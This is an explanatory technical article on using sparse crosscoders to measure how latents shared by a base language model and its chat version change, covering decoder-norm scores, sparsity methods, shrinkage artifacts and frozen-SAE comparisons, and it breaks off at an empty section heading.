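# Measuring how latents shared by a base model and its chat version change

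## How a crosscoder describes one latent in two models

Chatbot developers usually train a language model in two stages. They first pretrain it on a very large body of text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. They then train the base model on conversations. This second stage, called chat-tuning, produces a chat model that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Because chat-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining, researchers expect it to change the network's internals only in limited ways. The study of these changes is called model diffing.

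*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., October 2024), a preliminary research note from Anthropic, introduced the crosscoder as a tool for model diffing. A crosscoder breaks the internal activity of both models into one common list of recurring patterns, called latents, and records how each latent looks in each model. The note's test used one million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Between four and five thousand latents belonged to each model alone, leaving about 99% shared. A shared latent may still have changed during chat-tuning, and the several ways to measure how much don't always agree.

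Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, trained a public crosscoder on Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. One of the crosscoder's shared latents seems to fire at the end of acronyms in parentheses, and in both models it raises the score of a closing parenthesis as the next token. A claim that chat-tuning changed this latent could mean several things. The chat model's internal signal for it could be twice as strong, or equally strong but pointing in a different direction in activation space. The chat model could also carry the signal after acronyms in computer code, where the base model had none. Or the signal could be identical, but the chat model's later layers could respond to it differently, so that the model closes the parenthesis less often. Each of these changes needs its own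 measurement, and the crosscoder's design makes some of them much easier to measure than others.

### Activations, sparse autoencoders and latents

These models are transformers, a type of network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, a transformer keeps a vector of numbers, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value after a given layer is the activation at that layer, written $\mathbf{h}$ below. In Gemma 2 2B, $\mathbf{h}$ has 2,304 entries.

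The single entries are hard to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition: a network can represent many more concepts than it has dimensions if it gives each concept a direction, lets the directions overlap, and relies on the fact that only a few concepts are present at any one token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions. It has an encoder, which computes how active each latent is, and a decoder, which adds the active latents back together:

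$$f_j(x) = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_j \cdot \mathbf{h}(x) + b_j), \qquad \widetilde{\mathbf{h}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the text up to the current token, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The encoder vector $\mathbf{e}_j$ and the bias $b_j$ determine whether latent $j$ fires and how strongly. The latent adds its decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_j$, multiplied by its activation, to the reconstruction $\widetilde{\mathbf{h}}$. Training adjusts $\mathbf{e}_j$, $b_j$ and $\mathbf{d}_j$ until the reconstruction comes close to the true activation with only a few latents active at a time.

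### From one model to two

A crosscoder extends the SAE to several sets of activations at once. Lindsey and colleagues first applied it to the layers of a single model, and then to a base model and its fine-tuned descendant. In the two-model case the same text goes through both models, which gives two activations for every token, $\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x)$ and $\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}(x)$. In the notation of Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, the encoder adds up evidence from the two:

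$$f_j(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{e}_j^{\text{base}} \cdot \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x) + \mathbf{e}_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot \mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) + b_j^{\text{enc}}\right)$$

The result is one number per latent. The decoder then uses that number twice, with a separate vector for each model:

$$\widetilde{\mathbf{h}}^{m}(x) = \mathbf{b}^{m} + \sum_j f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{m}$$

Here $m$ stands for either base or chat, and $\mathbf{b}^{m}$ is a constant offset for that model.

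Suppose that at some token the base activation contributes 3 to the encoder's sum, the chat activation contributes 5, and the bias is −2. The latent's activation is then 6, so the base reconstruction receives $6\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}$ and the chat reconstruction receives $6\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}$. If the base activation had contributed 0 and the chat activation 8, the sum would still be 6, and each reconstruction would receive the same vector as before.

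A crosscoder is mathematically close to an ordinary SAE on the base and chat activations concatenated into one vector. It differs in how training makes the latents sparse.

### Two ways to make the latents sparse

The original crosscoder uses an L1 penalty. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a follow-up from the same team at Anthropic, give the loss for two models, which in the present notation is the average over inputs of

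$$\sum_{m} \|\mathbf{h}^m - \widetilde{\mathbf{h}}^m\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right), \qquad m \in \{\text{base}, \text{chat}\}$$

The first term is reconstruction error. The second is the price of using a latent, and $\lambda$ sets how high that price is.

The penalty multiplies the activation $f_j$ by the decoder lengths because training could otherwise lower it by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors, without changing the reconstructions. For example, halving the encoder vectors and the bias halves $f_j$, and doubling both decoder vectors makes up for it. The product of activation and decoder length stays the same under this rescaling. The length of one decoder vector is not meaningful on its own, since it depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. The ratio of the two lengths and the angle between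 the vectors are meaningful, because any such rescaling multiplies both vectors by the same factor.

The penalty adds the two lengths, whereas an SAE on the stacked vector would use the length of the whole stack, $\sqrt{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$. A latent with lengths 1 and 0 and a latent with lengths 0.71 and 0.71 both have a stacked length of 1, but their sums are 1 and 1.42. The summed penalty therefore favors latents that write to only one model. Lindsey and colleagues wanted this because they were looking for model-specific latents. They note that when such latents aren't needed, the stacked version gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that the stacked version produces no latents exclusive to one model.

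The alternative is BatchTopK, which Minder and colleagues carried over from work on SAEs. It drops the penalty and imposes a budget. For each input $x_i$ in a batch of $n$, and for each latent, training computes the score

$$v(x_i, j) = f_j(x_i)\left(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

A BatchTopK crosscoder keeps the $n \cdot k$ highest scores in a batch of $n$ inputs and sets every other activation to zero. This keeps an average of $k$ latents per input, so a complicated input can use more than $k$ if others in the batch use fewer. The loss is then reconstruction error plus a small auxiliary term that trains latents that have stopped firing to activate again. After training, there is no batch to rank scores across, so the crosscoder uses a fixed threshold, which is the lowest score kept in each training batch, averaged over batches.

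L1 penalizes the total amount of activation, which pushes every contribution toward zero, including useful ones. BatchTopK limits how many latents are active and puts no direct pressure on decoder lengths. This difference matters when interpreting those lengths.

BatchTopK also introduces a bias in favor of shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it is chosen over a latent that lowers the error by 1.0 in one model and not at all in the other. They tried giving each model a separate budget. This produced more latents that looked chat-only, but the number that closer testing confirmed as specific to the chat model did not rise, so they kept the joint budget. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which deals with fine-tuning on narrow tasks, treats the same bias as a serious fault, because the limited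 slots go to shared latents and the differences are lost. The L1 version has this bias too. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that a shared latent incurs the penalty twice but also reduces error twice, which gives it an advantage whenever the dictionary has fewer latents than the models have concepts, as real dictionaries do. A latent being classed as shared is therefore rather weak evidence that nothing changed, since training favors using one latent for both models wherever one works tolerably well.

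### Two decoder vectors but one activation

Each latent in a crosscoder has two decoder vectors, one for each model, and a single activation shared by both. Measuring how a shared latent changes depends on this difference.

Lindsey and colleagues explain that a crosscoder counts a pattern in two layers as the same if it fires on the same data, even if its direction differs, whereas an earlier dictionary method required the same direction in both. Their choice was sensible because they found that directions drift a good deal from layer to layer within one model. But it means that the crosscoder assumes a latent fires on the same data in both models and does not measure whether it does. Length and direction each have a base value and a chat value, which anybody can compare using only the trained weights, but firing has no separate values to compare. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and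 Chat Models*, an informal account from the researchers who trained the BatchTopK crosscoder, explains that once the crosscoder detects a concept, it has to reconstruct the concept in both models, though it may do so differently in each. The account also mentions a variant, the tied crosscoder, which, unlike the standard design, allows one latent to have different activation strengths in the two models.

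The encoder has a separate vector for each model, but the size of $\mathbf{e}_j^{\text{base}} \cdot \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x)$ is not a reliable test of whether the base model contains the pattern, because nothing in the loss requires both activations to contribute to $f_j$. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, showed the effect of this in crosscoders trained across eight layers of a single model. They blanked out one layer's activations at a time at the crosscoder's input and measured how much each latent's activation changed. They converted the result into a score from 1, when only one layer matters, to 8, when all layers matter equally. The score was about 2 on this test but above 7 when calculated from decoder lengths, which means the latents wrote to nearly all layers but depended on about two of them.

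That experiment compares layers, not a base model with a chat model, and Demou and colleagues distinguish their finding from the known problems in the two-model case, so the numbers don't transfer. But the reasoning seems to apply to two models as well. Base and chat activations for the same token are often very similar, and when they are, an encoder can use either one and lose little. A small encoder contribution from the base model is then weak evidence that the base model lacks the pattern.

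### Four kinds of change

The possible claims about the parenthesis latent can now be stated more exactly.

A latent changes in strength when the two models' activations contain different amounts of it. On a given input $x$, the latent adds a vector of length $f_j(x)\,\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|$ to the base reconstruction and one of length $f_j(x)\,\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|$ to the chat reconstruction. Both lengths include the factor $f_j(x)$, so their ratio depends only on the lengths of the two decoder vectors. This ratio also determines whether a latent is classed as shared, chat-only or base-only. However, it compares reconstructions, which can understate how much of the latent the models' real activations contain.

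A change in direction is a change in where the decoder vector points, whatever its length. The standard measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors,

$$\cos\theta_j = \frac{\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}} \cdot \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}}{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|\,\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|}$$

which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that a low value marks an old concept which the fine-tuned model has put to a new use. They had not tested the idea.

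A change in firing context is a change in the set of inputs on which the pattern occurs. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving refusals. A base model might have a latent for an assistant turning down a request, and the fine-tuned model might have nearly the same latent, possibly with an identical direction, except that it also responds to the part of the user's message that prompted the refusal. Because the crosscoder uses a single activation for both models, it cannot represent this difference directly, so the difference has to appear elsewhere, if at all. It can also look like a change in strength. If the pattern occurs in the base model on only half of the inputs where the latent fires, the base decoder vector that fits best on average will be shortened.

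Minder and colleagues say their crosscoders cannot distinguish a latent that is new in the chat model from an old latent that has begun to fire on different inputs. They consider this a significant limitation of their work.

The remaining kind of change is in downstream effect, meaning what the later layers do with the latent. Chat-tuning adjusts those layers too, so an identical vector at an identical token could lead to different output. A crosscoder trained on one layer doesn't capture this, so one has to intervene in the running model. Minder and colleagues did so with a latent that fires on requests for harmful instructions. They added its chat decoder vector to the chat model's activations, scaled to the highest activation they had observed, while the model processed the question "How do I make cheese?" The model replied that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home,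 cited the need for knowledge and safety precautions, and then offered some general information anyway. This shows that the latent has a causal effect in the chat model, but it doesn't measure a change, because the latent is chat-only and there was no matching test in the base model. For a shared latent, one could measure the change by running the same intervention in both models and comparing the results.

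Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether the differences that crosscoders find reflect differences in how the models compute or only more superficial differences in representation.

### The main test bed: Gemma 2 2B

Much of the detailed evidence comes from one pair of models, Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the two models' activations from layer 13 of 26. They chose the middle layer because they expected it to have the richest representations. Each crosscoder has 73,728 latents, 32 for every dimension of the activation. They trained the crosscoders on two passes through 100 million tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web text, and LMSYS-Chat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots.

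At the start of training, each crosscoder's encoder and decoder weights for the base model are exact copies of those for the chat model. Every latent therefore begins with two decoder vectors of equal length and a cosine of 1, so any difference at the end comes from training. The researchers also aimed for the same sparsity in both crosscoders, about 100 active latents per token, so that neither would look better merely because it used more latents. The L1 crosscoder had about 112 active latents per token after the first pass through the data, so they raised its sparsity penalty slightly for the second. On held-out text, the finished L1 crosscoder explained 83.6% of the variance in the base activations and 84.9% in the chat activations, compared with 88.1% and 87.0% for the BatchTopK crosscoder.

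Some of the variance that the crosscoder misses affects the chat model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues took base activations, added the difference between the crosscoder's two reconstructions, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and compared the predicted next tokens with the chat model's own. This closed 59% of the gap between base and chat behaviour over full responses, for both crosscoders. When they instead added the part of the difference that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct, the gap closed by slightly more. Over the first nine tokens of a response, the reconstructed difference closed 78% of the gap and the unreconstructed part closed much less. Some of what chat-tuning changed is therefore not in any latent, so no metric on latents can detect it.

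The crosscoder from Kissane and colleagues, which has 16,384 latents and an L1 penalty, covers the same two models at the same point in the network and serves as an independent check. A crosscoder needs both models to process identical text, but Gemma's official chat format, which puts special markers around each turn, often breaks the base model. Kissane and colleagues therefore used plain labels for the two speakers. Minder and colleagues kept the official format, and 40% of the chat-only latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder fired mainly on those markers, so even the formatting of the training text affects which latents a crosscoder finds.

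In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 62,373 of the 73,728 latents count as shared, which requires their two decoder vectors to be roughly similar in length. Minder and colleagues concentrated on the 134 that count as chat-only. They say they left the shared latents relatively unexplored and that these probably also contain important differences between the models.

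## Comparing decoder norms

How much a latent's two decoder vectors may differ in length before it stops counting as shared depends on which score and which cut-offs a study uses. Both scores in use are functions of one number, the ratio of the chat length to the base length:

$$r_j = \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|}{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|}$$

Both models share the latent's activation, so the ratio of its contributions to the two reconstructions is also $r_j$ on every input. This makes $r_j$ the crosscoder's estimate of how much chat-tuning amplified the latent. A ratio of 2 means the latent is twice as strong in the chat model as in the base model, and 0.5 means it is half as strong.

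One number has to cover all inputs, however. Hold the other latents fixed, and let $\mathbf{y}^m(x)$ be the part of model $m$'s activation that they leave unexplained. The decoder vector with the smallest squared error is then

$$\mathbf{d}_j^m = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\mathbf{y}^m(x_i)}{\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

This ratio is an average that gives more weight to inputs that activate the latent strongly. Suppose the parenthesis latent is twice as strong in the chat model as in the base model on code, but equally strong in both on prose. If it fires at 10 in code and at 5 in prose, equally often, the ratio is $(2 \cdot 100 + 1 \cdot 25)/125 = 1.8$, although no input shows a 1.8-fold change. A latent that had become 1.8 times as strong everywhere would give the same result. So would a latent that always fires at the same level, if the base model lacked it on about 44% of the inputs where it fires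 and had it at the same strength as the chat model on the rest.

### Two scores for one ratio

The ratio runs from zero to infinity, so researchers usually convert it to a score between 0 and 1. Minder and colleagues use the norm difference score,

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right)$$

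and others use the norm share,

$$R_j = \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|}{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|}$$

Some papers put the base model's decoder norm in the numerator of $R$. Here the numerator is the chat model's norm, so both scores rise as the latent gets stronger in the chat model.

Papers credit these formulas to different sources. Minder and colleagues credit $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ to Lindsey and colleagues. *Delta-Crosscoder* credits $R$ to the same note, while Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, credit $R$ to Mishra-Sharma and colleagues. In their running text, Lindsey and colleagues refer only to "relative norms" and write out neither formula. But when describing an experiment on the input and output of a single layer, they mention latents with between 0.3 and 0.7 "relative decoder norm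 weight" on the output side. That wording fits a share of a total better than a scaled difference, so $R$ is probably closer to the original.

Written in terms of the ratio, the scores are

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}} = \begin{cases} r/2 & \text{if } r \le 1 \\ 1 - \dfrac{1}{2r} & \text{if } r \ge 1 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad R = \frac{r}{1+r}$$

For a latent whose decoder norm is twice as large in the chat model, $\Delta_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{2}(1 + \frac{2-1}{2}) = 0.75$, but $R = \frac{2}{3} \approx 0.67$.

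| Ratio $r$ (chat to base) | $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.25 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Both scores rise with $r$, so they rank latents in the same order, and they never differ by more than about 0.09. But the same cut-off corresponds to a different difference in length on each score. A score of 0.7 means a 1.67-fold difference on $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ and a 2.33-fold difference on $R$. At 0.95, the differences are 10-fold and 19-fold. If a paper reports a "relative norm" without the formula, readers can't tell which of these a cut-off means.

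Both scores also flatten toward the ends of their ranges. Going from equal lengths to a doubling moves $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ by 0.25, but going from 5-fold to 10-fold, which is also a doubling, moves it by only 0.05. The logarithm of $r$ is easier to use for tracking amplification because every doubling of $r$ adds the same amount.

### What the class boundaries leave out

Minder and colleagues count a latent as base-only if its $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ is at most 0.1, as shared if it lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and as chat-only if it is at least 0.9. For scores above 0.5, the ratio of the chat decoder norm to the base decoder norm is $r = 1/(2(1-\Delta_{\text{norm}}))$. Expressed as ratios, the base-only class goes up to 0.2, the shared class runs from 0.8 to 1.25, and the chat-only class starts at 5.

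This means a shared latent can be at most 25% stronger or 20% weaker in the chat model. The definition excludes strongly amplified latents, so a search for them among the shared latents would find none. A latent that chat-tuning doubled, tripled or quadrupled in strength belongs to no class.

There are plenty of latents in that position. The last row of this table is what remains after subtracting the published counts from the size of the dictionary:

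| Class | $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0–0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4–0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 0.9–1 | 3,176 | 134 |
| No class | the rest | 15,546 (21%) | 11,216 (15%) |

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the latents in no class outnumber the chat-only latents by more than 80 to 1.

Dead latents, which fire on almost nothing, may account for part of the remainder. Minder and colleagues exclude them from their analyses but don't say whether these counts exclude them too. During the first pass through the training data, 7.8% of the L1 crosscoder's latents were dead, or about 5,750. If the counts omit that many, roughly 9,800 live latents (13% of the dictionary) still fall between the classes. If the counts include them, many are probably in the shared class, because every latent starts with two identical decoder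 vectors, and training changes these little if the latent stops firing early. Minder and colleagues also sorted the latents of the smaller public crosscoder from Kissane and colleagues, and those classes do add up to the full 16,384: 265 chat-only, 98 base-only, 14,652 shared and 1,369 "other".

Other studies use different cutoffs. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* treats latents with relative norms between 0.3 and 0.7 as shared. It reports about 225 chat-specific and 60 base-specific latents for the same crosscoder in which Minder and colleagues count 265 and 98. Lindsey and colleagues had used the 0.3–0.7 band in their single-layer experiment and called it arbitrary. If the score is $R$, this band covers changes from a 57% loss of strength to a 2.3-fold gain. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call a latent exclusive to one model only above 0.95 or below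 0.05, which requires at least a 10-fold difference on either score. These different cutoffs make the share of latents that "stayed the same" hard to compare across studies.

Ignoring moderate changes can hide the effects of preference tuning. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) compared the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with a copy trained further with SimPO, a method that pushes a model toward the answers people prefer. They trained a BatchTopK crosscoder with 114,688 latents on both models. No latent scored below 0.1 or above 0.9 on $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$, and most scored between 0.3 and 0.6, which corresponds to decoder norm ratios from 0.6 to 1.25. The researchers found these differences too subtle to interpret, and suggest that further tuning mostly adjusts surface preferences without adding new representations.

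But a latent at 0.3 has lost 40% of its strength. If SimPO works by turning existing concepts up or down, the effect should appear in changes like this. Boughorbel and colleagues instead compared each of the two chat models with the base model, using separate crosscoders, and had a language model categorize the latents specific to the chat models. Their main results, such as a 32.8% rise in safety and moderation, describe how each category's share of latents differs between the two crosscoders, not how strongly any latent fires or writes. These results also rest on few latents. The published percentages fit totals of about 112 and 89 latents, in which case the safety category went from 18 latents to 19, and a 43.8% rise in linguistic capabilities was from 7 latents to 8.

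### Larger activations in the chat model

A ratio of 1 indicates an unchanged latent only if the two models' activations are about the same size overall. Minder and colleagues observe that in Gemma 2 2B the chat model's activations are larger, which shifts the whole distribution of $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ to the right. They take this as a sign that the chat model amplifies the representations it shares with the base model.

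If everything in the chat activation is 10% longer, a latent that has otherwise stayed the same has a ratio of 1.1 and a score of 0.55. The shared class is then no longer centered on the typical latent. A latent rises above the class if its ratio is 14% higher than the typical latent's, but falls below it only if its ratio is more than 27% lower. This probably means that most of the 11,216 unclassed latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder lie above the shared band, though the published counts don't separate the two sides.

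For most purposes, a latent's strength relative to the others matters more than an increase that affects every latent equally. Transformer layers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before processing it, which largely cancels a uniform increase.

 

The usual remedy is to scale each model's activations to the same average size before training. Lindsey and colleagues did this for the layers of a single model, so that each layer contributed comparably to the loss. With two models, it also keeps the one with larger activations from dominating the loss, since activations that are 10% longer carry 21% more squared error. But if the extra size comes from a few very strong latents, shrinking the whole activation can make every unchanged latent look weaker. Dividing each latent's norm ratio by the median ratio after training avoids this. Either correction hides a real amplification shared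 by all latents, so it makes sense to report the overall factor too.

### The L1 penalty and complete shrinkage

In an L1 crosscoder, the sparsity penalty distorts the ratio itself. Take a latent that fires at a constant level of 1 and whose direction is already correct. Let $c$ be the amount of the latent in one model's activations. The crosscoder chooses the decoder length $\ell$ for that model to minimize

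$$(c - \ell)^2 + \lambda\,\ell, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \ell = \max\left(c - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\ 0\right)$$

The penalty thus shortens both decoder vectors by the same fixed amount, so the shorter one loses a larger share of its length. Suppose that amount is 1. If the chat activations contain 4 units of the latent and the base activations contain 2, the lengths are 3 and 1, and a 2-fold difference looks like a 3-fold one. With 6 units and 2 units, the lengths are 5 and 1, so a 3-fold difference looks like a 5-fold one and the latent counts as chat-only. With 3 units and 1 unit, the true ratio is again 3, but the base vector shrinks to zero and $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ is 1.

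Minder and colleagues call this last outcome complete shrinkage. The base model still contains the latent, but the crosscoder no longer reconstructs it there, so it ends up in the base reconstruction error. They looked for such cases using latent scaling, which tests how well a latent's chat vector fits the base model's activations. Of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder, 2,132 (67%) fitted the base activations more than 0.6 times as well as the chat activations, compared with 1 in 134 in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The L1 figure also includes latents with a different fault, where the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent.

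The pattern held for other models. In Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B, 49.5% and 58.1% of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents failed the test, against 13.4% and 11.8% for BatchTopK. Minder and colleagues also compared models before and after further training on medicine or reasoning, where the L1 failure rates were 95.5% and 98.3%. They report a rate of 0% for BatchTopK in both cases, but it had found no latents specific to the further-trained model that could fail the test.

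These results also weaken the case for dividing latents into classes. Lindsey and colleagues had found three obvious clusters of relative norms, which suggested the labels base-only, shared and chat-only. Minder and colleagues conclude that the clean split is a product of the L1 loss. Their evidence comes from chat-only latents, and they used shared latents only as a reference group. The algebra above implies that the L1 loss also exaggerates moderate differences in shared latents, and the L1 crosscoder does have more latents between the classes than the BatchTopK crosscoder, but we can't tell from those counts how large the effect is.

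BatchTopK has no such penalty, so it avoids this distortion. Minder and colleagues also ran patching tests, in which they inserted latents' contributions into a running model. The results support using $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ to identify important latents for BatchTopK but not for L1.

Another option is the penalty on the length of the stacked vector. In the same simplified case, with $c^{\text{base}}$ and $c^{\text{chat}}$ for the amounts in the two models, the solution multiplies both lengths by one common factor,

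$$1 - \frac{\lambda/2}{\sqrt{(c^{\text{base}})^2 + (c^{\text{chat}})^2}}$$

as long as this is positive. With 6 units and 2 units, both vectors shrink by 16% and the ratio stays at 3. For measuring how much a shared latent has been amplified, this looks like the better of the two penalties.

### The pull toward shared latents

The bias toward shared latents, which occurs under both sparsity methods, also affects the norms, because a crosscoder with too few latents can use one latent to represent two different things. If a new concept in the chat model tends to occur together with a different pattern in the base model, a single latent can write the concept to the chat reconstruction and the pattern to the base reconstruction. Both decoder vectors are then long, so the ratio of their norms is near 1, and only the angle between them shows the change.

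Jiralerspong and Bricken saw the bias in synthetic data, where they knew which concepts were exclusive. They created 2,048 concepts, of which 51 were exclusive to each of two artificial models, and found that crosscoders learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones. They then trained a standard BatchTopK crosscoder on two chat models from different developers, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and picked out the 500 latents with the highest norm share for each model. Even these latents wrote to both models. The median norm share for Llama was 0.884 in Llama's group and 0.173 in Qwen's, so the median latent's decoder vector was 7.6 times as long in Llama for the first group and 4.8 times as long in Qwen for the second. By the 5-fold standard, more than half of Qwen's 500 latents would not count as exclusive, even though one would expect two unrelated models to differ more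 than a base model and its chat version do.

Three modified designs counter the bias, and each has consequences for what the norms mean.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents to represent what the models have in common. Each of these latents has the same decoder vector in both models, and its sparsity penalty is 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal one. With this change, the latents exclusive to one model fired less often and were easier to interpret. But because a shared latent has the same decoder vector in both models, the ratio of its decoder norms is always exactly 1, so we can't tell from the norms whether chat-tuning strengthened the concept it represents.

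Jiralerspong and Bricken introduce the dedicated feature crosscoder, which reserves part of the dictionary for each model. A latent in Llama's part reads from and writes to Llama only, and gets no training signal from errors in reconstructing Qwen's activations. On the synthetic data, this design recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false positives.

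To check the real models, they translated each latent's vector into the other model with a separately trained linear map. They then added the vector to both models' activations and had a language model rate how similar the effects were. The dedicated design's exclusive latents more often had effects that didn't carry over, while shared latents scored almost the same in both designs. But in the dedicated design the researcher chooses the share of exclusive latents in advance (5% in the main example), so that share is no longer a finding. For shared latents, both decoder vectors can still vary freely, so the ratio keeps its meaning.

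To capture the small, rare changes that narrow fine-tuning makes, *Delta-Crosscoder* adds a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\|\left(\mathbf{h}^{\text{ft}} - \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}\right) - \sum_j f_j\left(\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{ft}} - \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\right)\right\|^2$$

Here "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model. A latent with two identical decoder vectors contributes nothing to the predicted difference. If the vectors are parallel, the contribution is proportional to $r - 1$, so on its own this term would reward the crosscoder for getting the ratio right. To make the differences easier to learn, the training data include each model's answers to 100,000 prompts, and both models process all of these answers.

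The design also marks 20% of the dictionary as shared and leaves those latents out of the sum above. Only the other 80% can explain the difference, and they have a smaller budget of active latents. If fine-tuning doubles the strength of a shared concept, training therefore encourages a non-shared latent to supply the extra amount. The shared latent's ratio could then stay close to 1 while the amplification appears as a seemingly new latent.

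*Delta-Crosscoder* reports tests on ten models with deliberately induced changes in behaviour. For each model, the researchers ranked the non-shared latents by norm share and examined the top three. Adding or subtracting those latents' vectors changed the induced behaviour. This is good evidence that the norm share helps find latents that affect such behaviour, but the tests don't show whether a latent with a ratio of 2 is really twice as strong in the fine-tuned model.

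## Measuring a latent's strength on real activations

A decoder norm ratio describes the crosscoder's reconstructions, which can miss part of what the two models' activations contain. Two other methods measure a latent's strength on the activations themselves. One runs a single frozen SAE on both models and compares how active each latent is. The other, latent scaling, keeps the crosscoder's latents and tests how well each latent's chat decoder vector fits each model's real activations.

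### Running one frozen SAE on both models

For the first method, a researcher trains an SAE on the base model, stops changing its weights, and passes the same text through both models. Latent $j$ then has a separate activation for each model $m$:

$$a_j^m(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{e}_j \cdot \mathbf{h}^m(x) + b_j\right)$$

Unlike a crosscoder, this method can show that a latent fires in one model and stays silent in the other on the same token. The simplest summary is the ratio of the mean activations:

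$$\rho_j = \frac{\sum_i a_j^{\text{chat}}(x_i)}{\sum_i a_j^{\text{base}}(x_i)}$$

A ratio of 2 means the latent is twice as active in the chat model on average. But changes in opposite directions cancel. If a latent rises from 4 to 6 on half of the tokens and falls from 4 to 2 on the other half, the ratio is 1. The mean absolute change over $n$ tokens counts both:

$$D_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left|a_j^{\text{chat}}(x_i) - a_j^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right|$$

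In this example it is 2. *From Weights to Features* (Ning, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to limit how far latents drift while a model learns a series of tasks. It leaves out tokens that hold chat-format markers or padding, which is also a sensible precaution when comparing base and chat models.

The absolute change depends on a latent's usual size, so a change of 5 is small for a latent that normally fires at 50 but large for one that normally fires at 5. One version of Ning and colleagues' method therefore measures each latent's change in units of its standard deviation. That version also compares pre-activations, the values before the nonlinearity, because a silent latent has an activation of zero however close it was to firing.

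If the chat model's activations are larger overall, as in Gemma 2 2B, nearly every latent will look stronger. *SharedSAE* (2026) trains one dictionary on four language models instead of freezing an SAE from one of them. It corrects for overall size by dividing a latent's total activation in each model by that model's total across all latents and comparing the shares. Like scaling the whole activation, this makes unchanged latents look weaker if a few others grow a lot.

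*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) instead divides each latent's change by the length of the original model's mean activation. This makes the changes comparable across model families, but it doesn't correct for activations that grow during fine-tuning. The method also averages activations over 115 neutral prompts before encoding them, so it can miss a latent that fires strongly on only two of those prompts, because the average may be below the latent's firing threshold.

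### What the 2026 studies measured

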